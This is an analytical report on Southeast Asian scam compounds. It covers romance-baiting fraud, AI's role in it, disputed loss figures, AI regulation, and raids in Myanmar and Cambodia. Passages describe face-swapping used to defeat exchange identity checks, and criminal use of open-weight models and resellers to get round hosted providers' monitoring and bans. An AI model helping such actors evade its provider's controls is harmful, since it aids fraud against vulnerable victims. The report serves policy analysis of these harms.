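# Where AI misuse concentrates when rules bind only those who comply: evidence from scam compounds

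## Scam compounds, AI rules and the actors those rules miss

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, some of them trafficked and held by force, run online fraud against people in other countries. The industry grew out of casinos and illegal online gambling in Southeast Asia. UN Geneva (2026) cites satellite imagery showing that 74% of compounds are in the Mekong region, with the heaviest concentrations in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Operators now use artificial intelligence to write scripts, translate messages and create fake faces.

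Governments and AI companies have written rules against such uses. These rules work on firms and people whom an authority can find and punish. The owner of a compound behind a militia's checkpoint is hard to find, and punishing them is even harder. The compounds are large and fairly well documented, so they are a good case for studying where AI misuse goes when other people follow the rules.

A compliant actor is a firm, person or state that follows a rule because others can identify it and it has something to lose. A non-compliant actor ignores the rule because nobody can or will enforce it. The same person can be both. For example, a compound owner who ignores every fraud law may still follow the rules of a bank that can freeze an account.

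### Who runs the compounds and who works in them

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 19 survivors, statements from others and 14 expert interviews. Survivors described compounds covering more than 500 acres, with armed guards, barbed wire, supermarkets, brothels and casinos, but the report gives an average of just over 13 acres for compounds along the Thai–Myanmar border. Some operations fill a single apartment, a gated house or a hotel, and some crews can pack up and move within 24 hours.

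The owners are mostly syndicates of Chinese origin, according to McPherson, who covers the industry for Reuters. Many began with gambling aimed at customers in mainland China. When China closed its borders during the Covid-19 pandemic, the enclaves in Myanmar ran short of Chinese staff and casino visitors, and their operators added online fraud, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024). *Compound crime* (2025), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), dates the industry's major expansion to the same period. The syndicates need local hosts. They settled easily in special economic zones, which governments had deregulated to attract investors (New Lines Institute, 2026). A haven is a place where officials, militias or weak policing let such operations continue.

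Managers tend to come from the criminal networks themselves. According to OHCHR, most of the people under them were deceived about the work or the conditions. Some knew they would be running scams and took the job for the money, but did not know they would be unable to leave. Survivors described confiscated passports, working days of 16 hours or more, and beatings for teams that missed their targets. OHCHR treats anyone recruiters deceived or coerced into this work as trafficked, whatever they agreed to at the start, so the line between "willing" and "trafficked" workers is less clear than news reports suggest.

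### How a romance-baiting scam runs

The compounds run fake gambling sites, impersonation scams and extortion schemes, but they are best known for romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a false friendship or romance with the victim and then steers them into a fake investment. This is also called pig butchering, because pigs are fattened before slaughter. USIP breaks the script into six steps, which fall into three stages.

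The scammer first picks someone from a group thought to be vulnerable, such as single people between 40 and 60, and sends a message that seems meant for somebody else, perhaps asking whether a meeting is still on. When the recipient replies that it is a wrong number, the scammer keeps the conversation going.

The scammer then builds trust, which can take months. They become the victim's friend or romantic partner, sometimes appearing on video calls, and show the victim an expensive life that clever investing supposedly paid for.

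The scammer then offers to share the investment. The victim buys cryptocurrency on an ordinary exchange (USIP names Coinbase and Gemini) and converts it into Tether, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar, and their issuers can often freeze them. Next the victim installs an investment app that the scammers control and moves the coins there. A fake dashboard shows large profits, which encourages more deposits, while launderers pass the real money through a chain of wallets. The scammer disappears once the victim has nothing left to send.

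The first two stages consist almost entirely of messages, so it is easy to see how a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI system that writes, translates and holds conversations, would help. AI also helps launder the money. USIP describes launderers who use face-swapping software to open exchange accounts under stolen identities. This defeats the exchanges' identity checks (also called know-your-customer checks), in which a supplier verifies who its customer is before or during service.

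### What the headline figures count

In July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that the estimate covers victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, so it counts their losses wherever the scammers were. It excludes Americans, who lost more than $10 billion to Southeast Asian schemes in 2024 according to the New Lines Institute, and it may well include frauds that didn't involve compounds. The Associated Press, in *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026), attributed the whole sum to groups based in Southeast Asia, which goes further than Koroleva's wording supports. The range is nearly $26 billion wide, which suggests that much of this activity can't be observed.

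News coverage also said that losses had at least tripled since 2023. Tabla (2026), in *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (the headline is in Singapore dollars), compares the new range with $18 billion to $38 billion for 2023. But the earlier estimate covered only victims in East and Southeast Asia (UNODC, 2024). Adding Australia and New Zealand probably explains only a modest part of the difference, since China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses. Losses probably rose steeply, but "tripled" is too exact for two estimates that cover different areas.

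Estimates of what the scammers earn are less well supported. USIP estimated worldwide revenue of $63.9 billion for 2023 by assuming that 500,000 scammers each bring in $350 every day. One account in OHCHR's interviews slightly supports the daily rate. Managers made a Bangladeshi man sign an 18-month contract to earn them $200,000, or about $365 a day. But a Thai survivor reported a daily target of $9,500. Both figures are quotas, and nobody knows how often workers met them. OHCHR also cites GI-TOC's figure of about $64 billion in annual profits, which appears to be USIP's revenue estimate relabelled as profits.

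OHCHR's February 2026 figure of "at least 300,000 people" from 66 countries is an estimate of everyone working in the scam operations, including managers and volunteers, not a count of trafficked people. Its sources are the USIP study, a statement by UN experts and an Interpol update, and the last two give only "hundreds of thousands". The number probably comes from USIP's table, which lists 100,000 scammers in Cambodia, 120,000 in Myanmar and 85,000 in Laos, a total of 305,000. The UN human rights office had already given the same Cambodia and Myanmar figures in 2023, but for people who might be held and forced to scam, as UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* records. A rough guess about captives thus seems to have become a rough guess about all workers. The New Lines Institute and the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), both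 repeat the 300,000 without a new count.

Better screening would help, but it is rare. Of the 6,364 people removed from one Laotian zone between September 2022 and December 2024, officials formally recognised 25 as trafficking victims.

### Whom AI rules bind

The wording of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, seems to cover romance baiting. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On paper, the Act also covers providers and users of AI outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it, so it would appear to apply to a compound whose workers use an LLM to court a pensioner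 in Lyon.

The rest of the Act places obligations on companies. Firms that place general-purpose models on the EU market must document them, inform the businesses that build on them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

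California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so fraud committed against one victim at a time will hardly ever qualify.

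Both laws assume a company that regulators can fine because its customers, staff and bank accounts are within reach. A fraud ring in a militia's territory has none of these under its own name. Its acts are already crimes everywhere, including in Myanmar and Cambodia, but no police force both controls the territory and wants to make the arrests. USIP describes enclaves with such strong armed protection that police struggle to get in. Survivors told OHCHR that they saw officers take payments from managers and learned that managers were warned of raids in advance. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) adds that fraud networks work in the gaps between police, financial intelligence units and private firms. Adding an AI offence to kidnapping and fraud would change little for operators who are unlikely to be arrested.

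### Why an operator would pay for a haven

If rules bite in some places and not in others, operators have a reason to move. Let V be the revenue a site would earn in a year if nobody closed it, q the chance that someone does, and c the cost of protection and supplies. With h for a haven and r for a regulated place, the operator prefers the haven when

V(1 − q_h) − c_h > V(1 − q_r) − c_r

This rearranges to V(q_r − q_h) > c_h − c_r. The revenue saved by the lower risk has to exceed the extra cost of bribes, guards and rent.

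In an invented example, a site could earn $20 million a year. In the haven, the chance of closure is 10% and costs are $5 million, so the operator expects a profit of 18 − 5 = $13 million. In the regulated place, the chance is 60% and costs are $1 million, so the expected profit is 8 − 1 = $7 million. The haven is more profitable as long as its chance of closure stays below 40%.

An operator's size also matters if protection costs the same for everyone. With these numbers, the break-even revenue is $8 million. An operator with $7 million in revenue would clear $1.3 million in the haven and $1.8 million in the regulated country, so it would stay there. If the regulated country policed harder and the chance of closure rose to 70%, the same operator would clear only $1.1 million there and would move to the haven. This is displacement, in which enforcement shifts a crime to another place, method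 or supplier without a matching fall in the total.

This fits UNODC's April 2025 release, carried by Scoop as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, which describes networks dispersing into the "areas of weakest governance". However, the inequality leaves out prison and treats a closed site as earning nothing for the year, whereas a crew that can move in a day may lose only a week or two of earnings. The faster a crew can recover, the less it gains from buying protection.

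### Operators still have to buy things

The main objection to the argument so far is that no compound is self-sufficient. Operators need internet links, social media accounts, exchanges that convert victims' savings into cryptocurrency and, increasingly, AI. Much of this comes from suppliers that comply with the rules. For example, the provider of a hosted AI model runs it on its own computers, so it can monitor use and close accounts, including those that other programs use through the model's interface (API). A rule on that provider can therefore affect a compound that police cannot enter. The same reasoning underlies anti-scam duties on platforms and banks. A supply that operators need and few providers control is called a chokepoint.

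Such a rule works differently from policing. If it adds the same cost in the haven and in the regulated place, that cost cancels out of the inequality, so the operator gains nothing by moving and profits fall in both places.

How far profits fall depends on the substitutes. Let k be the cost of getting around the supplier's rule, say by buying accounts in other people's names, and s the cost of doing without that supplier, including any loss of quality. Profits fall by whichever is smaller. In the invented example, if k is $3 million and s is $0.5 million, the haven site still clears $12.5 million. One possible substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. How well it works as a substitute depends on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best hosted models. Another is access to a hosted model through a reseller.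 Guarantee marketplaces, usually on Telegram, hold payments in escrow between sellers of criminal services and their buyers, and they make such resellers easier to find and trust. The crudest substitute is more captive workers. Compounds relied on them before chatbots were any good, which limits how much any rule about AI alone can reduce profits.

### Three ways it could go

If the argument from site choice is right, misuse should gather in havens. Operations that lose one protected site should turn up at another of similar size, and enforcement elsewhere should push more operations into havens.

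If supplies matter more than territory, misuse would instead concentrate around the least watchful suppliers. Operators in different countries would use the same few resellers, models and payment services, and after a ban they would switch suppliers without moving. Pressure on one careless supplier could then reduce misuse more than a raid on a compound.

Misuse could also scatter into small sites that need no militia because nobody notices them. Since the recent raids, UNODC researchers have seen some crews move into villas and other ordinary properties. "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," the UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin told reporters, according to the Associated Press. A villa with six workers is far harder to find than a walled town, and a chatbot that does the work of several people would make such a small site more profitable.

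## Myanmar's border compounds and the raids that moved them

Myanmar has had two large scam districts. The bosses of Laukkaing, on the Chinese border, lost it soon after a rebel offensive began in October 2023. The other district stretches along the Moei River, opposite Thailand, around the town of Myawaddy. Soldiers, militias and Thai officials have cracked down there repeatedly since February 2025, yet in November 2026 operators were still moving from one guarded site to the next, reportedly with militiamen working as paid drivers. Armed groups allied with the same army protected both districts, so that protection alone can't explain why only one closed.

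### Laukkaing

Laukkaing is the capital of Kokang, a mountainous region of Shan State. According to Firstpost, the army drove out a rebel force, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), around 2009, and four linked families, the Ming, Bai, Wei and Liu, came to dominate the town. Chinese state television said the Ming group had 10,000 people working for it at its peak, KVIA reported. China's highest court put that group's takings above 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for 2015 to 2023, according to Sahara Reporters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported 29 billion yuan for the Bai group. Some of the courts' figures combine gambling with fraud, so adding them up would not give victims' total losses.

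Most of the victims and most of the captive workers were Chinese. From May 2023 Chinese police pressed the armed groups in Kokang and two other border areas, Mong La and Wa, to close the centres and let the workers go, according to USIP. The junta, which had seized power in a 2021 coup, refused to stop the business and was almost certainly profiting from it, according to a BBC report that Rainbow Radio Online (2026) reposted. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic rebel groups, including the MNDAA, attacked the junta's militias in Kokang. The BBC says Beijing tacitly backed the attack. USIP's *China Forces Myanmar Scam Syndicates to Move to Thai Border* (2024) describes the Chinese campaign as an opportunity for the MNDAA to expel the rival militia that ran the centres. The alliance then took the town.

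Myanmar's authorities and the rebels both handed people over to China. The Ming patriarch killed himself in November 2023 as the authorities moved to arrest him, and in January 2024 they handed over Bai Suocheng, head of the Bai family, according to Caixin Global's timeline. Members of the Ming family also ended up in Chinese police custody after the rebels captured the town. China executed 11 members of the Ming group on 29 January 2026 and four of the Bai group within days. Bai Suocheng, who had also been sentenced to death, died of illness, DW reported. On 13 October 2026 courts in Fujian sentenced three leading members of the Wei group to death, three others to life and 55 more to between three and 24 years, according to Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026). Few other governments have punished compound bosses nearly this severely.

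China also brought home more than 40,000 of its citizens, according to state-backed media cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Myanmar Became a Global Center for Cyber Scams*. The syndicates largely survived. USIP found that China's campaign forced many centres in northern Shan State to close "and more to migrate to Karen State", on the Thai border. Jason Tower, then USIP's Myanmar head, told The Record that enforcement had also pushed much of the activity into southern Shan State.

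Chinese pressure has also consistently led the syndicates to target more Westerners, according to an analysis by Tower cited in The Diplomat (2025). The syndicates can change whom they target without needing a new building.

### Who holds the ground around Myawaddy

A senior Thai police official said in 2025 that up to 100,000 people might be working in the compounds along the Moei. Most of the syndicates in Karen State operate on land held by the Karen National Army (KNA), a militia that leases it to them, sells them utilities, guards their gates and helps with smuggling and trafficking, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*. A single landlord therefore supplies nearly everything counted in the haven's extra cost in the site-choice inequality.

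According to the US Treasury, survivors of KK Park, one of the biggest compounds, reported that the soldiers guarding it wore KNA insignia. The KNA grew out of the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia that worked under the army, and took its present name in March 2024. Its leader, Saw Chit Thu, does not control everything himself. USIP (2024) ties one commander, Tin Win, to the KK Park and Huanya compounds and describes another, Mote Thun, as almost as powerful as Chit Thu. Farther south, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), another pro-army militia, protects compounds such as Tai Chang and Deko Park. The Karen National Union (KNU), which is fighting the junta, holds land between and around them.

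The junta has reason not to push these militias hard because it is fighting a civil war and needs them as allies. When the KNU's soldiers closed in on a major army base on the border, Chit Thu sent troops into Myawaddy, according to USIP's *Myanmar Scam Hubs Revive Fast After China Eases Pressure on Junta*. Thailand has no authority across the river, but it controls the Thai electricity and telecoms that the syndicates used, and it can arrest people who cross.

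The militias had already shown how they handle outside pressure. Karen News' *BGF Militia leader Instructs Foreign Scammers to Leave* (2024) reported that in May 2024 a Colonel Saw Tin Win, apparently the commander USIP ties to KK Park, announced that foreigners running scams had to leave by 31 October. USIP read the billboards that followed as a signal to China that the army and its militia had a plan. The hubs revived once Beijing eased its pressure.

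### February 2025: power cuts and 7,000 releases

In early 2025 traffickers lured the Chinese actor Wang Xing to Thailand with a fake film job and took him to compounds in Myanmar. The outcry in China led Beijing to send senior police officials to both countries, according to Tower, now at GI-TOC. Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel to five border areas, and the militias promised to "eradicate" the compounds.

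Myanmar's border militias could evidently empty a building in a morning when they wanted to. In an October 2025 investigation, AFP followed a Chinese worker it calls Sun. On the morning of 12 February, Sun was repairing phones when an armed group arrived, loaded dozens of workers into pickup trucks and drove them to a militia camp. Within hours Sun was on a ferry to Thailand.

The militias released about 7,000 people, some 5,400 of them Chinese. By the Thai official's upper figure, 100,000 people were still inside, so roughly one worker in fifteen had been released. The Diplomat argued at the time that the releases were meant to relieve Chinese pressure and protect the industry, and that having to repatriate so many people at once overstretched Thailand and left the militias in control of the public account of events.

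Events over the following months fit that argument. AFP's satellite images showed building work resuming at several compounds within weeks. By September, KK Park had a new section, and at least five new ferry crossings linked the compounds to the Thai bank. C4ADS, an American non-profit, examined 21 compounds in Myawaddy Township and found construction or expansion at 14 of them since January. Operators also adapted to the power cuts, using solar panels for electricity and Starlink dishes for internet access.

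### KK Park, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, state media announced a raid on KK Park, where up to 25,000 scammers may have worked. Weeks of demolition followed, and officials said that by 13 December they had demolished 413 buildings and that they would clear the remaining 222.

Outside analysts saw less damage than officials reported. Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, cites a count by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London non-profit, which found that the first wave flattened 31 structures and partly damaged at least 78 more. Heavy machinery often left roofs and floors intact, and one analyst thought someone might intend to reuse the buildings. The count covers only the first wave, so it doesn't directly contradict the official figures. But most of KK Park's buildings still looked wholly or partly intact in imagery from 4 December.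 Either crews worked very fast over the next nine days, or officials counted damaged buildings as demolished.

The raid emptied the site, at least for a while. Eric Heintz of the International Justice Mission (IJM), an anti-trafficking organisation, told Kinetz that operators could not restart there at the same scale. But only about 1,500 workers reached Thailand through official channels. Four workers who fled said some colleagues had followed their bosses elsewhere. One company moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to nearby Huanya so that a gold investment scam could resume quickly. More than 200 African workers went to another compound, Apollo, and others left for Cambodia and places farther away.

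### Shunda Park, November 2025

On 21 November 2025 KNU forces stormed Shunda Park, a compound in DKBA territory. *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026) reports that about 3,000 people were working there. High earners lived on the upper floors. Workers who missed their targets went to isolation rooms with Wi-Fi, where they could earn their release by resuming scams.

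The KNU kept the evidence and by December had handed Thai authorities 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards. The FBI later sent staff to help examine the devices and interview workers. Investigators identified the site's Chinese operators, and Thai police arrested two alleged ringleaders who were apparently returning to Myanmar from Cambodia. At KK Park, by contrast, state television had shown a steamroller crushing rows of computers. The government's newspaper called claims that soldiers were destroying evidence "astonishing" and said officials had collected all of it properly.

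The KNU had its own reasons to attack, since the DKBA is its enemy in the war. This suggests that raids of this kind depend on where the front line runs.

### Where the operations went

The best evidence of movement is phone location data. IJM obtained commercial advertising data, in which each record gives a device's coordinates and internet address, and shared it with reporters. Some devices active in KK Park shortly before the October raid were active in January 2026 at Hpakalu, a new compound, according to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

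IJM also identified 25 compounds in satellite images that had appeared or grown significantly since October 2025, and the Associated Press checked the imagery. Many lie deeper inside Myanmar than the old riverside complexes. Tower told Hogan and colleagues that some newer operations use temporary buildings, generators and satellite internet so crews can take them apart quickly.

The phone data covers only devices that share their location, and the published account doesn't give the number that reappeared at Hpakalu. Phones can also change hands, and analysts could remove only some of the advertising fraud they found in the data. The images don't show what people do inside the buildings. Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who maps compounds from images with ten-metre resolution, lists suspected 2026 construction separately because some of it may turn out to be something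 else.

The industry was already growing before the raid, so some of the 25 sites might have gone up anyway. Nobody has published a headcount for them. The phones show that some operations moved, but not whether the total fell.

In September 2026 the KNA was escorting scam operators daily from Shwe Kokko, its headquarters town, to a new complex at Kyawkayhta, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The KNA had bought the land in 2023 and started building in 2025, so it had somewhere to move them before the latest demolitions began.

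Others went 231 kilometres south to Payathonzu, a border town held by the DKBA. In DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026), residents said that soldiers and militiamen collected at least 100,000 baht ($3,000) per Chinese passenger at three checkpoints. If a scammer takes in $350 a day, as USIP assumes, he or she would cover $3,000 in about nine days. Both militias have repeatedly denied protecting the syndicates.

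### Were the raids staged?

The government describes a "zero tolerance" campaign against foreign criminals who had settled in lawless borderlands, and it has demolished buildings. By October 2026, state media had counted 140 scam buildings found in Shwe Kokko since May, and the last 63 were being torn down, according to KIC News. In November, officials said 90% of six-storey buildings and 30% of five-storey ones had been demolished, but did not give the total number of buildings.

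Critics say the targets were chosen for show. A Shwe Kokko resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said crews had torn down empty shells and avoided active sites. An investigator told Hogan and colleagues that the syndicates got advance warning and left before the raids. Karen News' *BGF sends fleeing telecom scam workers to Hpa-An* (2025) reported that witnesses saw the KNA take fleeing workers to hotels in the state capital after the KK Park raid. Locals said IT specialists and wealthy Chinese people were among them, but the outlet could not verify this.

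Much of this testimony is anonymous, and a completely fake campaign would not explain why operators are paying to leave Shwe Kokko. The evidence fits better with real raids that spare the people in charge. In the most recent raids, on 27 November 2026, junta troops entered three sites in Myawaddy and detained more than 150 workers, whom an eyewitness saw driven to the militia's own liaison office, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026). Thai forces arrested another 41 people who had crossed the river. The report mentions no arrests of owners or commanders.

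### American sanctions

The United States has targeted the compounds' protectors instead. It sanctioned the KNA, Saw Chit Thu and two of his sons in May 2025, nine people and companies linked to Shwe Kokko that September, and the DKBA and four of its leaders in November 2025. On 19 November 2026 it added the DKBA's commander-in-chief and Saw A One, the colonel in charge of security around Three Pagodas Pass, where Payathonzu is, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026).

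US sanctions freeze property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with the people named. Saw A One responded that he lives by farming and has no assets abroad, according to Karen News' *Scam Relocation Services Emerge Along Thai-Karen Border as Human Trafficking Continues* (2026). If that is true, the sanctions affect him little. They probably matter more to the Thai-linked companies that the United States sanctioned alongside the DKBA in 2025, since those companies are more likely to need banks.

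### Why Laukkaing closed and Myawaddy did not

China had the motive and the means to act against the compounds in Laukkaing. Its citizens were the main victims, the town was on its border, and it could put pressure on the armed groups on both sides of the war. But pressure alone doesn't explain the outcome there, because the Myawaddy compounds kept growing even though China also pressed hard in February 2025 and got thousands of its citizens back.

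The other difference is who ended up holding the land. In Kokang, the MNDAA retook a town it had lost in 2009 and had strong reason to keep Beijing satisfied. Around Myawaddy, the landlords who profit from the compounds are still there. The KNU might have driven them out as the MNDAA did in Kokang, but an attempt in April 2023 failed, and by late 2024 China's priorities had changed. Tower told VOA that Beijing had become much more focused on the regime's survival, which a large rebel victory on the Thai border would threaten.

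The seizure of Shunda Park suggests that taking territory can work without a powerful neighbour's involvement, at least for one compound. Controlling a wider area is harder. The KNU formally banned scam construction in the district around Kyawkayhta, but the KNA built its new complex there anyway.

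## Cambodia's crackdown and the Prince Group

Cambodia's government doesn't depend on militias, unlike Myanmar's junta, which tolerates the compounds partly because it needs the militias that host them. The Cambodian People's Party has dominated the country for more than four decades and controls the police and the courts. Even so, compounds have flourished there since the mid- to late 2010s. In July 2025 the government began its largest campaign against them, and in August 2026 it announced that no large ones remained. Many do seem to have closed, but very few of the powerful people accused of protecting them have been arrested.

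### How a government can be a haven

Loughlin (2025) describes how the Cambodian state protected the compounds. Politically connected businessmen owned the land, the state gave foreign operators citizenship and honours, and officials either opened no investigations or quietly dropped them. A militia can offer land and guards, but it can't grant a fugitive citizenship or license a casino. Cambodia also has banks that deal in dollars, and its casinos launder criminal money into them on an enormous scale, according to *Policies and Patterns* (Sims, 2025).

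Sims and colleagues asked 51 scholars, journalists, diplomats, activists and survivors why the industry arose in Cambodia, and all of them named corruption. Sims argues that the ruling party uses money from its business allies to keep the security forces loyal, and that scams have joined logging and land deals as a source of that money. The researchers chose whom to interview, so the unanimous answer is weaker evidence than it seems. They had also planned to interview 10 to 15 officials, but the authorities jailed the Cambodian researcher who was due to conduct those interviews, and none took place.

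Sims's most serious allegations are that a cousin of Prime Minister Hun Manet sits on the board of Huione Group, whose marketplace served scammers, and that Sar Sokha, the interior minister, invested in the Jinbei casino alongside Chen Zhi, the founder of Prince Group. Sokha's ministry leads the police campaign against the compounds. According to The Phnom Penh Post, the government called Sims's report politically motivated and unscientific. Hun Manet has denied knowing what Prince Group was doing.

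A state is in most ways a better haven for scam compounds than a militia, but it is easier to pressure. Saw A One, the militia colonel in Myanmar, could answer American sanctions by saying he had no assets abroad. Cambodia has foreign investors and tourists, and its banks need foreign partners, so outside rules partly bind it.

### How much money is at stake

The usual estimate of Cambodia's scam revenue is $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year. UNODC and USIP produced the lower figure by assuming that 100,000 workers each bring in $350 a day, which comes to $12.8 billion over 365 days. Sims applied the same daily rate to a newer headcount of 150,000, which gives $19.2 billion. That headcount came from a project funded by the US aid agency.

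The two ends of the range therefore differ only in the number of workers. Both assume the $350 rate, which is weakly supported and also underlies USIP's worldwide estimate. If the true average were $200, the same headcounts would give $7.3 billion to $11 billion.

Sims divides the upper figure by a 2022 GDP of $32 billion and gets 60%. On that basis the lower figure, $12.5 billion, is 39%. But Melbourne Asia Review's *How online scam centres have enabled crime syndicates to infiltrate Cambodia* puts $12.5 billion at about a quarter of GDP, while *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts it at roughly half. Those shares imply a GDP of about $50 billion and $25 billion respectively. The comparison is also loose because GDP measures value added, whereas these figures are gross takings, and some of the money probably leaves the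 country with foreign owners. Sims calls the estimates rough. Still, they show why a government might be reluctant to close the industry, since even $7.3 billion is not far below the $9.3 billion that Cambodia earned from garment and textile exports in 2022.

### The Prince Group

Prince Group is a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property, banking and casinos. Chen Zhi was born in China, became a Cambodian citizen and advised Hun Sen and his son and successor, Hun Manet. According to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*, Chen gained a minister-level advisory post in 2020 after donating more than $18 million to the government.

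In October 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The US Department of Justice accused him of directing forced-labour compounds across Cambodia that ran romance-baiting scams. The US Treasury designated Prince Group a transnational criminal organisation, and Britain imposed sanctions. Fox Business' *Billions in bitcoin seized by DOJ from massive 'pig butchering' crypto scam* reported that, according to prosecutors, the operation took in up to $30 million a day at its peak. A full year at that rate would come to $11 billion, nearly all of the lower national estimate, so either the peak was short or that estimate is too low.

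Prosecutors also filed a civil forfeiture complaint against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion and already in American custody. A civil forfeiture case is brought against property, so it can go ahead even if the owner is not on trial. The government has to show that the coins are proceeds of the fraud or were used to commit it, and anyone with a claim to them can contest the case.

Cambodia was defensive at first. Then Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea moved against Chen with asset seizures, sanctions or travel bans, according to a GI-TOC account quoted by Asia Sentinel. Cambodian authorities arrested Chen on 6 January 2026 and sent him to China the next day. They also suspended Prince Bank's operations.

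The United States therefore holds the bitcoin, while Chen is in Chinese custody. No Chinese verdict or American forfeiture ruling appears to be public. Asia Sentinel wrote in early 2026 that China would probably execute him, as it had just executed members of the Ming and Bai groups from Laukkaing. Where he stands trial matters for the Cambodians around him, because an American trial might have put evidence about officials in Phnom Penh on the public record, and Beijing has less reason to embarrass a close ally.

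Cambodia has its own case against the group. The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026) reports that investigators have linked 198 companies to it, about half of them registered abroad. Courts have issued 32 arrest warrants, and authorities are seeking Interpol notices for at least 29 people who fled. The courts have frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts, along with casinos, other buildings and thousands of properties worth nearly $1 billion.

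These assets are frozen, and the courts have not yet decided whether to confiscate them. Officials are considering whether the state should run the properties temporarily or take them over permanently. If it takes them over permanently, the government will decide who uses the buildings next.

### The campaign in the government's own figures

Hun Manet signed a nine-point order against online scams on 4 July 2025. He warned officials that failure to comply would count in decisions on "appointments, transfers or terminations", according to BowerGroupAsia's *Cambodia’s Crackdown on Online Scams Balances Sovereignty and Strategic Cooperation*. The government has since published several sets of results. One appears in *Breaking the Chain* (2026), by the state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse. The anti-scam commission gave another to diplomats that August, according to Associated Press' *Cambodia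 claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). The commission's head, Chhay Sinarith, provided a third in October.

| Reported by | Period | Sites | Suspects | Foreigners sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agence Kampuchea Presse | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 30,000 inspected, 737 scam centres closed | 2,773 sent to court | 21,100 |
| Associated Press | July 2025 to 20 August 2026 | 793 investigated, 624 raided | 3,477 in pre-trial detention | 58,266 |
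| The Straits Times | July 2025 to September 2026 | 910 investigated | 5,778 charged and detained | 22,892 |

These figures don't fit together well. Police had supposedly closed 737 centres by June, yet they had raided only 624 sites by late August. The number of foreigners sent home nearly triples between the first two rows and then falls by more than half, even though each count starts in July 2025. Different definitions might explain this, since the 58,266 may include people whom officials counted as rescued. The government hasn't published a full list of the sites, so outsiders can't check.

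An earlier claim is even harder to believe. In March 2026 officials said that more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left voluntarily since the previous June and that police had arrested and deported 30,000 more, according to DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026). The total of 240,000 is well above the higher estimate of 150,000 workers. At $350 a day each, they would have brought in almost $31 billion a year, far more than the figure the government had dismissed as unscientific. Many of the 210,000 may have been gamblers, traders or casino staff.

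Cambodia also passed a law against technology-enabled scams, which took effect in April 2026. Bosses can get life in prison if their operations led to torture, unlawful confinement or death, and fines go up to about $250,000. Landlords and recruiters are also liable, with fines of up to $1,000 per illegal worker. The fine for a building with 1,000 such workers would be at most $1 million, which they would bring in within three days at the assumed rate. The threat of prison probably matters more, if the courts use it against owners.

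On 28 August 2026 the commission announced "the complete eradication of large-scale online scam operations". Hun Manet repeated the claim at a conference in Phnom Penh in September, adding that syndicates were trying to split into smaller operations. The official counts kept rising after the announcement. Between 20 August and the end of September, the number of locations investigated rose by 117 and the number of people in detention by about 2,300, though some of the increase may reflect a backlog of old cases.

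### What outsiders found

The most detailed check on the campaign is Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026). Its researchers confirmed 86 compounds using testimony, satellite images and visits to 75 of the sites. They found credible evidence that police or other officials had entered 24 of the 86 during the campaign to rescue people, make arrests or investigate. At seven others, workers had escaped or walked out in large numbers with no police reported nearby.

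The count misses raids that nobody filmed or reported, and Amnesty accepts that officials probably acted at more places than it could verify. It also ends in April 2026, four months before the government declared victory, so it can't show whether the August claim was true. In October Sinarith said the authorities had investigated all 86 "major scam centres" identified during the campaign, which doesn't mean they closed them all. The number matches Amnesty's, and Amnesty had sent the government its locations on 30 April, but Sinarith didn't say in published remarks whether the two lists are the same.

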